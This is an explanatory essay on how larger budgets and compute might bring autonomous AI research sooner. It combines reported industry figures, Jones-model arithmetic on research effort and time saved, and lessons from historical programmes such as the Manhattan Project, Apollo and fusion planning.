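# How Funding and Compute Translate into Time Saved for Autonomous AI Research

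## Autonomous AI research and what it would mean to get it sooner

An autonomous AI research system is an AI system that takes a research project from question to checked result with little or no human direction. Weaker versions already exist. The large AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results while they build the next models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, two of the leading developers, claims to have a system that chooses the question, does the work and judges the answer without human direction. OpenAI has set a target date for something close to such a system. More money might bring such a date forward. How far depends on what each extra dollar buys, how much research that adds, and how much time the added research saves.

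### Assistants, directed agents and autonomous systems

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into four kinds of work: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and collecting the data), running them, and analysing the results. It describes a range of automation, from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers doing every stage.

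Assistants, agents under human direction and autonomous systems differ in who chooses the work and who judges the result. An assistant does one piece of work on request, such as finding a bug or plotting a result, and a person decides what comes next. An agent under human direction plans, writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours, but a person chooses the task and decides whether to believe the result. An autonomous system makes both decisions itself. Checking results matters as much as choosing tasks, because a system that produced a hundred plausible findings a day for people to verify would mostly shift their work to verification. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that a language model that writes a research paper is not necessarily an AI scientist, and reserves that term for systems that also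 run experiments, interpret them and revise their hypotheses.

The research institute Epoch AI rates AI involvement on a scale from AL0 (none) to AL5, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, which is full autonomy, it finds a problem, devises a solution, and builds, tests and deploys it, all without a human. AL4 is harder to place because supervision can range from reading every line to glancing at a summary, but a person still writes the prompt, so it probably belongs with the directed agents.

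Autonomous research began on a small scale in laboratory science. Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues described in the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised its hypotheses from the data. But a bigger budget does little to make yeast grow faster. Most experiments in AI research are computer programs, so more chips allow more experiments, and the better models that result can be used to do better research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "AI R&D" to mean scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and mostly leaves aside drug discovery and materials science. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate research in this narrower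 sense, and the timing of that automation is what an AI company's budget could most directly change.

### How far the companies had got by the end of 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first deadline. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system is a directed agent by the distinctions above.

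The figures OpenAI published with the announcement fit this reading. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. eWeek notes that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

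OpenAI's 2028 target is an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision", so the company could meet it with a system that falls short of AL5.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September 2026, applies Epoch's scale to the company's own work, using internal records such as Slack messages. As of August, Claude was at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", for 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February according to Mint. (Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The index measures who does the work and only indirectly how fast it goes, because a task that Claude leads can still wait days for its supervisor to look at it.

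Both sets of numbers are self-reported, and OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary. It isn't clear which way the companies would want to skew them, because a developer has reasons to look advanced to investors but careful to regulators.

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the nearest thing to an outside check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders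 can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports two further findings relevant to funding. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the 12 may be far too high. Still, the gap between 12 and roughly 2 is too wide to confidently attribute to overestimation alone. Some of it could well be real, because individual researchers can get through much more work while the laboratory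 as a whole speeds up by much less when that work has to pass through steps that did not get faster.

The same assessment found that AI was helping mostly as a research assistant, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and relayed the finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

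The companies' formal thresholds are harder to interpret. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic judged that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People disagree about how much AI is already speeding up AI research, but much less about whether it can do that research alone. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief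 executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

### What a research budget buys

A developer that wants to get from here to an autonomous system sooner can spend extra money on five main things.

- Human researchers and engineers.
- Experimental compute. "Compute" is computing capacity, meaning chips and the data centres and power that run them, and people measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Experimental compute is the part that goes into trying out ideas.
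- Training compute, which goes into the final training run of a model meant for release.
- Inference compute, which runs a model after training, whether for customers or as a research worker.
- Data, including the simulated practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

These categories overlap. Research labour is the thinking, coding and judging that goes into research, and a laboratory can now get it by paying salaries or by buying inference compute. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. Inference can also produce data. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. Chan and colleagues want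 companies to track headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending (roughly, how much goes to machines rather than wages), partly because these measures would show a shift between human and AI labour.

AI companies can also reassign chips quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Extra compute bought for one purpose can therefore be used for another.

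A larger budget buys more inputs, more inputs produce faster research progress, and faster progress brings autonomous AI research sooner. Some of the gain can be lost at each step. A company may have the money for chips before anyone can deliver them, doubling the inputs may yield much less than twice the progress, and a given increase in pace saves less time when the wait is short than when it is long.

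Four terms are needed to follow money along this chain.

Time saved is how much sooner a developer would reach a stated goal with extra budget than with its baseline budget. If a company would have reached its goal in March 2028 and extra money gets it there in December 2027, the money saved three months.

The baseline is the spending and inputs expected over time without the extra budget, including growth already under way. If the company already planned to double its stock of chips next year, that doubling is part of the baseline, and only chips beyond it count as extra.

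An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more experimental compute, with the same staff and data, raised the pace of progress by 0.4%, the elasticity would be 0.4. Elasticities are hard to measure in real laboratories because the other inputs never stay fixed. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that use of coding agents and available compute had both grown, so that record does not give an elasticity for either.

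The binding constraint is the input for which an extra dollar would speed progress most, while more of the others would add little. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude generated more of Anthropic's code, human code review became the slow step. Spending more on generating code would then mostly have lengthened the reviewers' queue. There is disagreement about which input is the binding constraint for AI research as a whole. OpenAI says that compute may come to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

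### Why "how much faster?" is an incomplete question

The question of how much sooner autonomous AI research would arrive if a company spent another $10 billion has no answer as it stands.

How much time extra money saves depends on what counts as autonomous AI research. A supervised researcher of the kind OpenAI wants by March 2028 and an AL5 system that needs no people are different goals, possibly years apart, and the same money could save a month on one and a year on the other. The time saved also depends on whether we measure progress for one company or for the whole field. Extra money might help a company in third place get there much sooner without changing when the first company does.

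Extra spending cannot save more time than remains between the day it starts and the baseline date. If OpenAI would hit its target at the end of March 2028 anyway, extra spending that starts in January 2027 could save at most fifteen months, and extra spending that starts in January 2028 could save at most three. The actual savings would be smaller because it takes time to get chips, hire people and do the research.

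The baseline is the most damaging thing to leave vague. Suppose a goal is four years away at the 2025 pace, and extra money would raise any pace by a quarter. The wait falls from 4 years to 3.2, which saves almost ten months. Now suppose the pace has already doubled for any reason, which is roughly METR's central estimate for Anthropic. The same money then cuts the wait from 2 years to 1.6, which saves less than five months. Someone who used the 2025 pace as the baseline would credit the money with saving twice as much time as it did.

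The current pace is also hard to determine. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing Anthropic's recent models with its earlier ones. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

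In late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next large training run "by at least six weeks, from November to January", to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside the company saw the November date, so outsiders cannot confirm the six-week delay. A company that claimed its extra billions had brought a date forward would face the same objection unless it had published the original plan first.

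## How extra research effort becomes time saved: the arithmetic

Converting a bigger budget into months saved requires a rule for how much extra effort speeds up research. Economists mostly use one that goes back to Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, which did not fit the records of industrialised countries. Jones modified one of these models to fit them. Recent work on AI progress uses his equation.

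### The Jones model

In the notation used here, the equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, A doubles.

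R is research effort, which can be a head count or a blend of inputs. In models with two inputs, such as the one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), R is a single quantity that combines compute and labour.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, which is R^λ divided by A^β. If β were zero, a team of constant size would improve technology by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, the same team achieves a smaller percentage each year because the easier improvements are gone. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this with computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That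 works out at a β of only about 0.2, because an 18-fold rise in effort bought almost twenty doublings. For the US economy as a whole, Jones gets a β of about 3 if λ is 1.

λ is the parallelisation penalty, the loss from doing research side by side instead of in sequence. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and twice the effort gives twice the pace. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort. λ is also the elasticity of the pace of research with respect to effort, at a given level of technology.

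### A fixed goal needs a fixed amount of work

Suppose the goal is to raise technology from its present level, A₀, to some higher level, A\*. Moving everything that involves A to one side of the equation, and adding up from today until the date T when research reaches the goal, gives

$$\frac{(A^{*})^{\beta} - A_0^{\beta}}{\beta} = \int_0^T R^{\lambda}\,dt$$

(If β is zero, the left side becomes the logarithm of A\*/A₀.)

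The left side contains the starting point, the goal and β, and a bigger budget changes none of them. So reaching the goal takes a fixed total of R^λ, added up over time. A bigger budget only makes the running total reach that amount sooner.

This makes β unnecessary for calculating time saved, which is useful because estimates of β vary widely. β does affect the total, but a baseline date is enough to determine it, since the total is whatever the baseline effort would add up to by that date. The calculation still requires λ, how effort would grow without the extra money, and how much the money adds.

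This holds only if the goal stays fixed and the research results don't feed back into research effort. If better AI systems do more of the research, R depends on A and β matters again.

### What a fourfold budget saves

The examples below assume that a fourfold budget buys four times the research effort from the first day, which is generous, and that λ is 0.5. Research therefore goes twice as fast at any given level of technology.

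The first example is a goal that is ten years away if effort stays constant. If extra funding doubles the pace, the same work takes five years, so the funding saves five years.

Real projects also have a serial floor, the part of their duration that no budget can shorten because its steps must follow one another. AI training runs, for example, can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*), and a laboratory that needs to see the results of one run before designing the next can't do both at once. Eight three-month runs in a row would take two years. If two of the ten years are serial in this way, the fourfold budget cuts the other eight to four, so the project takes six years, and even an unlimited budget couldn't bring it below two.

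It is unclear how long the floor is for autonomous AI research. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around long runs: improving an already trained model and finding methods that reach the same capability with less training. They found no direct evidence on how much long processes hold research back. Faster chips would also shorten each run, but they come more from better technology than from buying more chips of the same kind.

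The assumption of constant effort is a much bigger problem, because AI companies' inputs are growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose that research effort grows at that rate too, and that the goal is five years away on this path. Writing g for the yearly growth factor, k for the multiple of the budget and T for the baseline wait, the new wait is

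$$T' = \frac{\ln\left(1 + \dfrac{g^{\lambda T} - 1}{k^{\lambda}}\right)}{\lambda \ln g}$$

With g = 3.3, k = 4, T = 5 and λ = 0.5, the research takes about 3.9 years instead of five, so quadrupling the budget for the entire period saves 1.1 years. It would save 2.5 years if baseline effort were constant instead of growing.

### Why a fast-growing baseline leaves so little to save

At 3.3-fold growth a year, research effort quadruples in just under 1.2 years without any extra money. A company that quadruples its budget today therefore has, from then on, the effort it would otherwise have had 1.2 years later, so it can't finish more than 1.2 years early.

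With the extra budget, the company actually finishes slightly less than 1.2 years early. It skips the 1.2 years of building up to fourfold effort, but it still has to do the research that the baseline would have included in that time. Effort was small then compared with what comes later, so making up that research takes only about a month near the end.

The general rule is

$$\text{time saved} < \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

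and the time saved gets closer to this ceiling as the goal gets further away. For a goal ten years off on the 3.3-fold trend, a fourfold budget saves a little under 1.2 years. With constant effort, the same budget saved five.

The maximum time a larger budget can save rises only with the logarithm of the budget, so even very large sums do not help much. If inputs are growing 3.3-fold a year, multiplying them by ten saves at most about 1.9 years, or about 1.75 if the goal is five years away. Raising the maximum to three years would take a budget about 36 times the baseline, and the budget would have to stay at that multiple as the baseline grows.

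The ceiling holds in any model, not just the Jones equation, where the pace of research depends only on what researchers already know and the inputs they have at the time. This includes models in which AI speeds up its own development. The ceiling also applies to goals that a company reaches partly through bigger training runs. It requires that all the inputs grow at least as fast as g and that the extra money multiplies each of them by k. Staff probably grow more slowly than chips. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grow roughly two- to threefold a year. If people were the only input that mattered and their number doubled each year, a fourfold increase would put a company two years ahead of its baseline, raising the ceiling from 1.2 years to two.

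The result also depends on the growth continuing. If research effort only doubled each year from now on, a fourfold budget would save about 1.5 years out of five, compared with 1.1 on the 3.3-fold trend. Slower baseline growth therefore makes extra money more valuable, provided the money can still buy more research effort. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown, a company with extra money might not be able to get more chips either.

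### Where the parallelisation penalty comes from

Part of the penalty is duplicated work. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this the "stepping on toes" effect, in which two groups either make the same discovery without knowing of each other or knowingly race for the same patent. A single company can avoid some of this by having its researchers talk to each other. Duplication is probably worse across the AI industry, where companies keep many results secret. Extra money spread over the whole field may therefore buy less progress than the same proportional increase at one laboratory.

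But communication takes up researchers' time. The best-known statement of this problem is Brooks's law, from the software engineer Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people who were making progress. The number of pairs who might need to talk also grows much faster than the team, from 45 among ten people to 780 among forty. Taken literally, Brooks's law means that λ is negative for a while, since more effort produces less progress. But the law describes people added late to a project, and a laboratory that hires two years ahead has time to make up the lost time.

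Some of the penalty arises when the choice of the next experiment depends on the result of the last one, because a second team can then only guess what to try. This overlaps with the serial floor, and the same delay should not count twice. In the examples above, the floor covers steps that take the same time on any budget, and λ covers the remaining research, where more effort helps but with diminishing returns.

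The Jones model is implausible for very large increases in effort, because a constant λ implies that enough effort can produce any speed. At λ = 0.5, a company could get ten years of research done in one month by multiplying its effort 14,400-fold. Trammell (2026) objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test the improvements, probably several times over. He argues that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. If he is right, a constant λ may be reasonably accurate for a fourfold increase in effort, which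 laboratories have been through before, but not for a thousandfold one.

Trammell also expects machine researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may try the same bad idea. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

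Whether λ applies depends on what the money buys. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a commentary on an earlier model of AI progress, gives the example of an AI system that takes over coding so the same researchers can work twice as fast. No extra work is done in parallel, so there should be no penalty. This seems right. At λ = 0.5, having four times as many researchers doubles the pace, but having the same researchers work four times as fast should nearly quadruple it, apart from any steps that don't speed up. Where money can buy faster work as well as more researchers, λ = 0.5 could understate the effect of spending.

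### How uncertain λ is, and when that matters

Estimates of λ vary a lot. Jones and Williams infer a plausible lower bound from the economic return on research. In their model, λ equals that return multiplied by research spending as a share of output, divided by productivity growth. Cautious figures for the US economy (a 30% return, a 2.2% share and 1.25% growth) give about 0.5. They also cite an earlier estimate of about 0.2 but doubt it, partly because it relies on patent counts. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some signs of publication bias. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75.

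All of these numbers describe economies or industries, mostly before AI did any research. None comes from inside an AI laboratory.

One reason for the disagreement is that λ and β are hard to tell apart. Progress per researcher could fall because researchers get in each other's way or because the remaining ideas are harder, and growth data alone don't show which. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lowers its β when it assumes a λ of 0.75, because crowding then accounts for part of the decline.

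AI data have the same problem. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, technology's growth rate divided by research effort's equals λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly triple every year, which puts the ratio near 1. λ and β could then both be 0.3, or both be 0.8. But the time saved on a fixed goal depends only on λ, so we couldn't calculate it even from perfect growth data of this kind.

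The table shows how much a fourfold budget saves at different values of λ.

| Baseline | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort, goal ten years away | 3.4 years | 5.0 years | 6.7 years |
| Constant effort, goal ten years away, two of them serial | 2.7 years | 4.0 years | 5.4 years |
| Effort growing 3.3-fold a year, goal five years away | 0.9 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

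With constant effort, the money could save about a third of the wait or about two thirds, because λ is unknown. On the fast-growing baseline, uncertainty about λ changes the estimated saving by only two or three months, and even at λ = 0.2 the fourfold budget would still save about nine months. A low λ reduces the benefit of the extra money, but it also reduces what the baseline gains from quadrupling its own effort 1.2 years later, so the head start saves nearly as much time as it would at a higher λ.

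So if a company's inputs are growing 3.3-fold a year, finding out how long that growth will last is more useful than estimating λ precisely. Trammell proposes an experiment that could help estimate λ. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Holding the problem and the time constant would help separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas getting harder to find.

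### Money that comes late, runs out or stays the same size

The examples so far assume that the money arrives at once and that the budget stays at four times the baseline until the end. The effect of relaxing these assumptions depends heavily on how fast the baseline grows. The figures below use λ = 0.5.

With constant effort, starting the fourfold budget two years into the ten-year project reduces the time saved from five years to four, because the project then takes two years plus half of the remaining eight. On the 3.3-fold trend, with the goal five years away, a two-year delay reduces the saving only from 1.1 years to 0.9, because most of the research happens near the end, when effort is largest. A two-year serial floor has the same effect on this path, whether the serial steps come at the beginning or the end.

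An early, temporary budget increase saves less time when research effort is growing than when it is constant. With constant effort, quadrupling the budget for one year gets two years' work done in that year and saves one year. On the growing path, quadrupling it for only the first year saves less than a month, because the extra work is small compared with what the company will do later anyway. If the company instead waits four years and then quadruples its budget until it reaches the goal, it saves about five months.

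The early increase still saves roughly eight times as much time per unit of extra input. The late increase saves about six times as much time in total, but it uses about fifty times as much extra input, because the baseline effort being quadrupled is more than a hundred times larger in the fifth year than in the first. The early increase has this advantage because of the parallelisation penalty, which means an extra researcher adds more to a small effort than to a huge one. At λ = 1, the timing of the extra input would make no difference. The advantage per dollar would be smaller if chips got cheaper in the meantime.

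Funders also usually commit fixed sums rather than multiples of a growing budget. Suppose a company receives an extra sum each year, equal to three times its present annual spending, until it reaches the goal, and prices stay constant. The extra money quadruples its budget today. After two years on the 3.3-fold annual trend, baseline spending has grown almost elevenfold, so the same sum adds less than 30%. By the fifth year it adds less than 3%. For the goal five years away, this money saves five to six weeks, compared with about thirteen months for a budget that stays at four times the baseline throughout.

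## What large research programmes show about money and schedule

In the Jones model, extra research effort always brings a goal closer, but real programmes have been less dependable. Governments have several times spent very large sums to reach a technical goal by a set date. Some of these programmes finished close to schedule and others missed by decades, and it is usually hard to tell how much the money affected either result.

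### The Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, but the American government spent little on it for more than two years. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), puts the government's first outlay at $6,000, in February 1940. Two scientific reviews in May and July 1941 disappointed Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, because neither promised a useful weapon soon. He changed his approach after seeing a British report that July, which estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

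By the time the large sums arrived, physicists had good reason to think a bomb would work, but they did not know how to make the material for it. Uranium-235 is less than 1% of natural uranium and chemically identical to the rest. In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not pick the best of four production methods, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November the project dropped one and took the other three to full scale without building pilot plants. On 1 December General Leslie Groves, the project's head, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day, Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, on which the plutonium route depended. Skipping stages later caused repeated shutdowns and repairs in the production plants.

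How late the project was depends on which forecast is used. The British report implied a bomb in 1943. Bush told President Roosevelt in March 1942 that a bomb was possible in 1944, then in December 1942 changed his estimate to the first half of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, about two weeks late by Bush's December estimate and at least half a year late by his March one.

The cost estimates were much further off. Bush's December report itemised $500 million, and the project spent about $2.2 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) cites an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, about a fifteenth of the final cost. The project probably came close to its last projected date because nobody held it to its budget. But extra money was already speeding up the work less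 by spring 1942. Gosling's account says the project had plenty of money by then but too little time.

### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 met that goal in July 1969, five months before the deadline. The programme cost $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. According to the Congressional Research Service, its most expensive year took 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's most expensive year.

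The physics of getting to the Moon was centuries old, and work on the main engine of the Saturn V rocket had begun before Kennedy's speech. The open questions were about engineering, such as whether that engine would burn steadily and whether two spacecraft could meet in orbit. NASA could work on many of them at once. Different contractors built the rocket, the command module and the lander, while astronauts practised meeting in orbit on the Gemini flights. NASA also saved time by flying all the stages of the Saturn V on its first test in 1967 instead of adding one stage per flight.

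Some of Apollo's delays would have been hard to shorten at any price. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, no American crew flew for more than twenty months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft. Spending peaked in fiscal 1966, three years before the Moon landing. Much of the remaining work was testing, and each flight depended on the results of the previous one.

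### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in fifteen years for about $3 billion. It finished in April 2003, more than two years early, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

Frederick Sanger and colleagues had published a reliable way of reading DNA in 1977, but at the 1990 price of several dollars a letter, the sequence alone would have cost more than the whole budget. The planners therefore left most of the sequencing until later and spent the early years mapping the chromosomes and developing cheaper methods. By the end, a finished letter cost less than ten cents. Laboratories could also read different stretches of DNA at the same time and fit them together afterwards, so the parallelisation penalty was probably small.

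In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private venture, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years. Within months the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner. The two groups announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public laboratories had produced most of their draft in little more than a year.

Competition clearly changed the public deadline, but it may not have saved the full two years, because cheaper sequencing might have brought the finish forward anyway. A new generation of automated sequencing machines reached the market at about the same time, and both sides bought them in large numbers. Celera also used the public project's data, which the laboratories posted online every day.

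### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. The goal was 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. The programme did much worse on quantity, as manufacturers had released only about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021.

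The programme committed well over $10 billion in 2020, and much of it paid for companies to overlap stages they normally do in sequence. Animal studies continued while the first volunteers received injections. Companies prepared trials of about 30,000 people before they had results from the smaller ones, and they manufactured doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This would have been very risky with private money, since a failed trial would have made the doses worthless. The government took on much of that risk and backed six vaccines based on three technologies.

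The steps that had to happen in sequence still took at least several months. The first two vaccines needed two injections three or four weeks apart, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second injection. The trials also could not finish until enough volunteers had caught the virus, which was the only one of these waits that adding volunteers could shorten.

The eleven-month timeline also depended on years of earlier research. Scientists had worked on messenger RNA, the molecule used in both of the first vaccines, long before the pandemic. Government and university researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had learned how to hold a coronavirus protein in the shape that best trains the immune system.

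Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccine was authorised first, took no Warp Speed money for development. They had a $1.95 billion advance order from the US government, and BioNTech received German public funding, so they aren't a clean example of development without government support. Still, their success suggests that Warp Speed did more to increase the number of doses and backup vaccines than to speed up the first vaccine.

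### The war on cancer

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget grew from about $230 million that year to more than $800 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. Supporters had talked of conquering cancer by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

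In 1971 nobody knew what turns a healthy cell into a cancerous one. The institute invested heavily in the theory that viruses were responsible, but viruses cause only a minority of human cancers. In 1976 a group in San Francisco showed that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. This important clue, which planners could not have scheduled, pointed researchers towards damage in a cell's own genes. Cancer also turned out to be many diseases, so a drug that cured most testicular cancer did little for lung or pancreatic cancer.

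The extra money paid for training researchers and for much of the biological research behind later treatments. But the programme had promised a cure by a set date before anyone knew what the cure would have to do.

### Fusion and the 1976 plan

Fusion is a rare case in which planners wrote down in advance when each level of funding would lead to a demonstration reactor, a power plant close enough to a commercial one for industry to copy. The Energy Research and Development Administration ran US fusion research during the energy crisis of the 1970s, and its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five funding levels, which it called "Logics".

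| Funding level | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | – | – |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.58 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.74 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.92 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

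(The costs are in constant 1978 dollars. The averages are the totals divided by the number of years.)

Logic IV would have delivered the reactor twelve years sooner than Logic II and cost $1.5 billion less in total. Construction costs were similar, but the laboratories would have run for fewer years under Logic IV. Logic V would have saved another three years, but it would have cost $5.4 billion more than Logic IV because it roughly doubled the spending on new facilities.

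These figures imply very different values of λ, the exponent on research effort in the Jones model. From Logic II to Logic III, the average annual budget rises by 27% and the pace by a third, which would put λ above 1. From Logic IV to Logic V, the budget rises by 68% but the pace by only 23%, which gives a λ of about 0.4. The comparison is rough because yearly spending varied a lot within each plan. Still, the planners evidently thought that fusion was short of money at the lower funding levels and that returns diminished at the higher ones.

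The dates depended on more than money. At the Logic III budget, the date for a reactor based on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, ranged from 1995 if the physics went well to 2005 if it went badly. That ten-year range is two thirds as long as the fifteen years between the dates for Logics II and V. ERDA also noted that the programme could aim for earlier dates on the same budget if it accepted more risk and built each machine with less evidence from the one before.

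Actual funding fell far short of the faster plans. Oil prices dropped in the 1980s, and so did interest in alternatives. The Department of Energy (1985) explained that changing energy and economic conditions had forced it to revise its priorities, and that the goal of a working reactor by 2000 dated from the energy crisis. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on magnetic fusion, in 1990 dollars, while ERDA's estimates implied a total of about $36 billion from the start of the programme to a demonstration reactor. The target date had by then slipped to 2020, and the country still has no such reactor.

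Fusion never received the budgets set out in the plan, and its supporters often blame the delay on this, citing a chart in which actual budgets run below the line for each Logic. The chart doesn't show that those budgets would have delivered fusion on time, because the plan's dates were guesses by people who were also asking for money. Within a few years of the plan, experimenters found that tokamak plasmas lost heat faster when they heated them harder, which made the physics more difficult. A well-funded programme might have solved that problem sooner, or it might have rushed into building an expensive reactor that didn't work.

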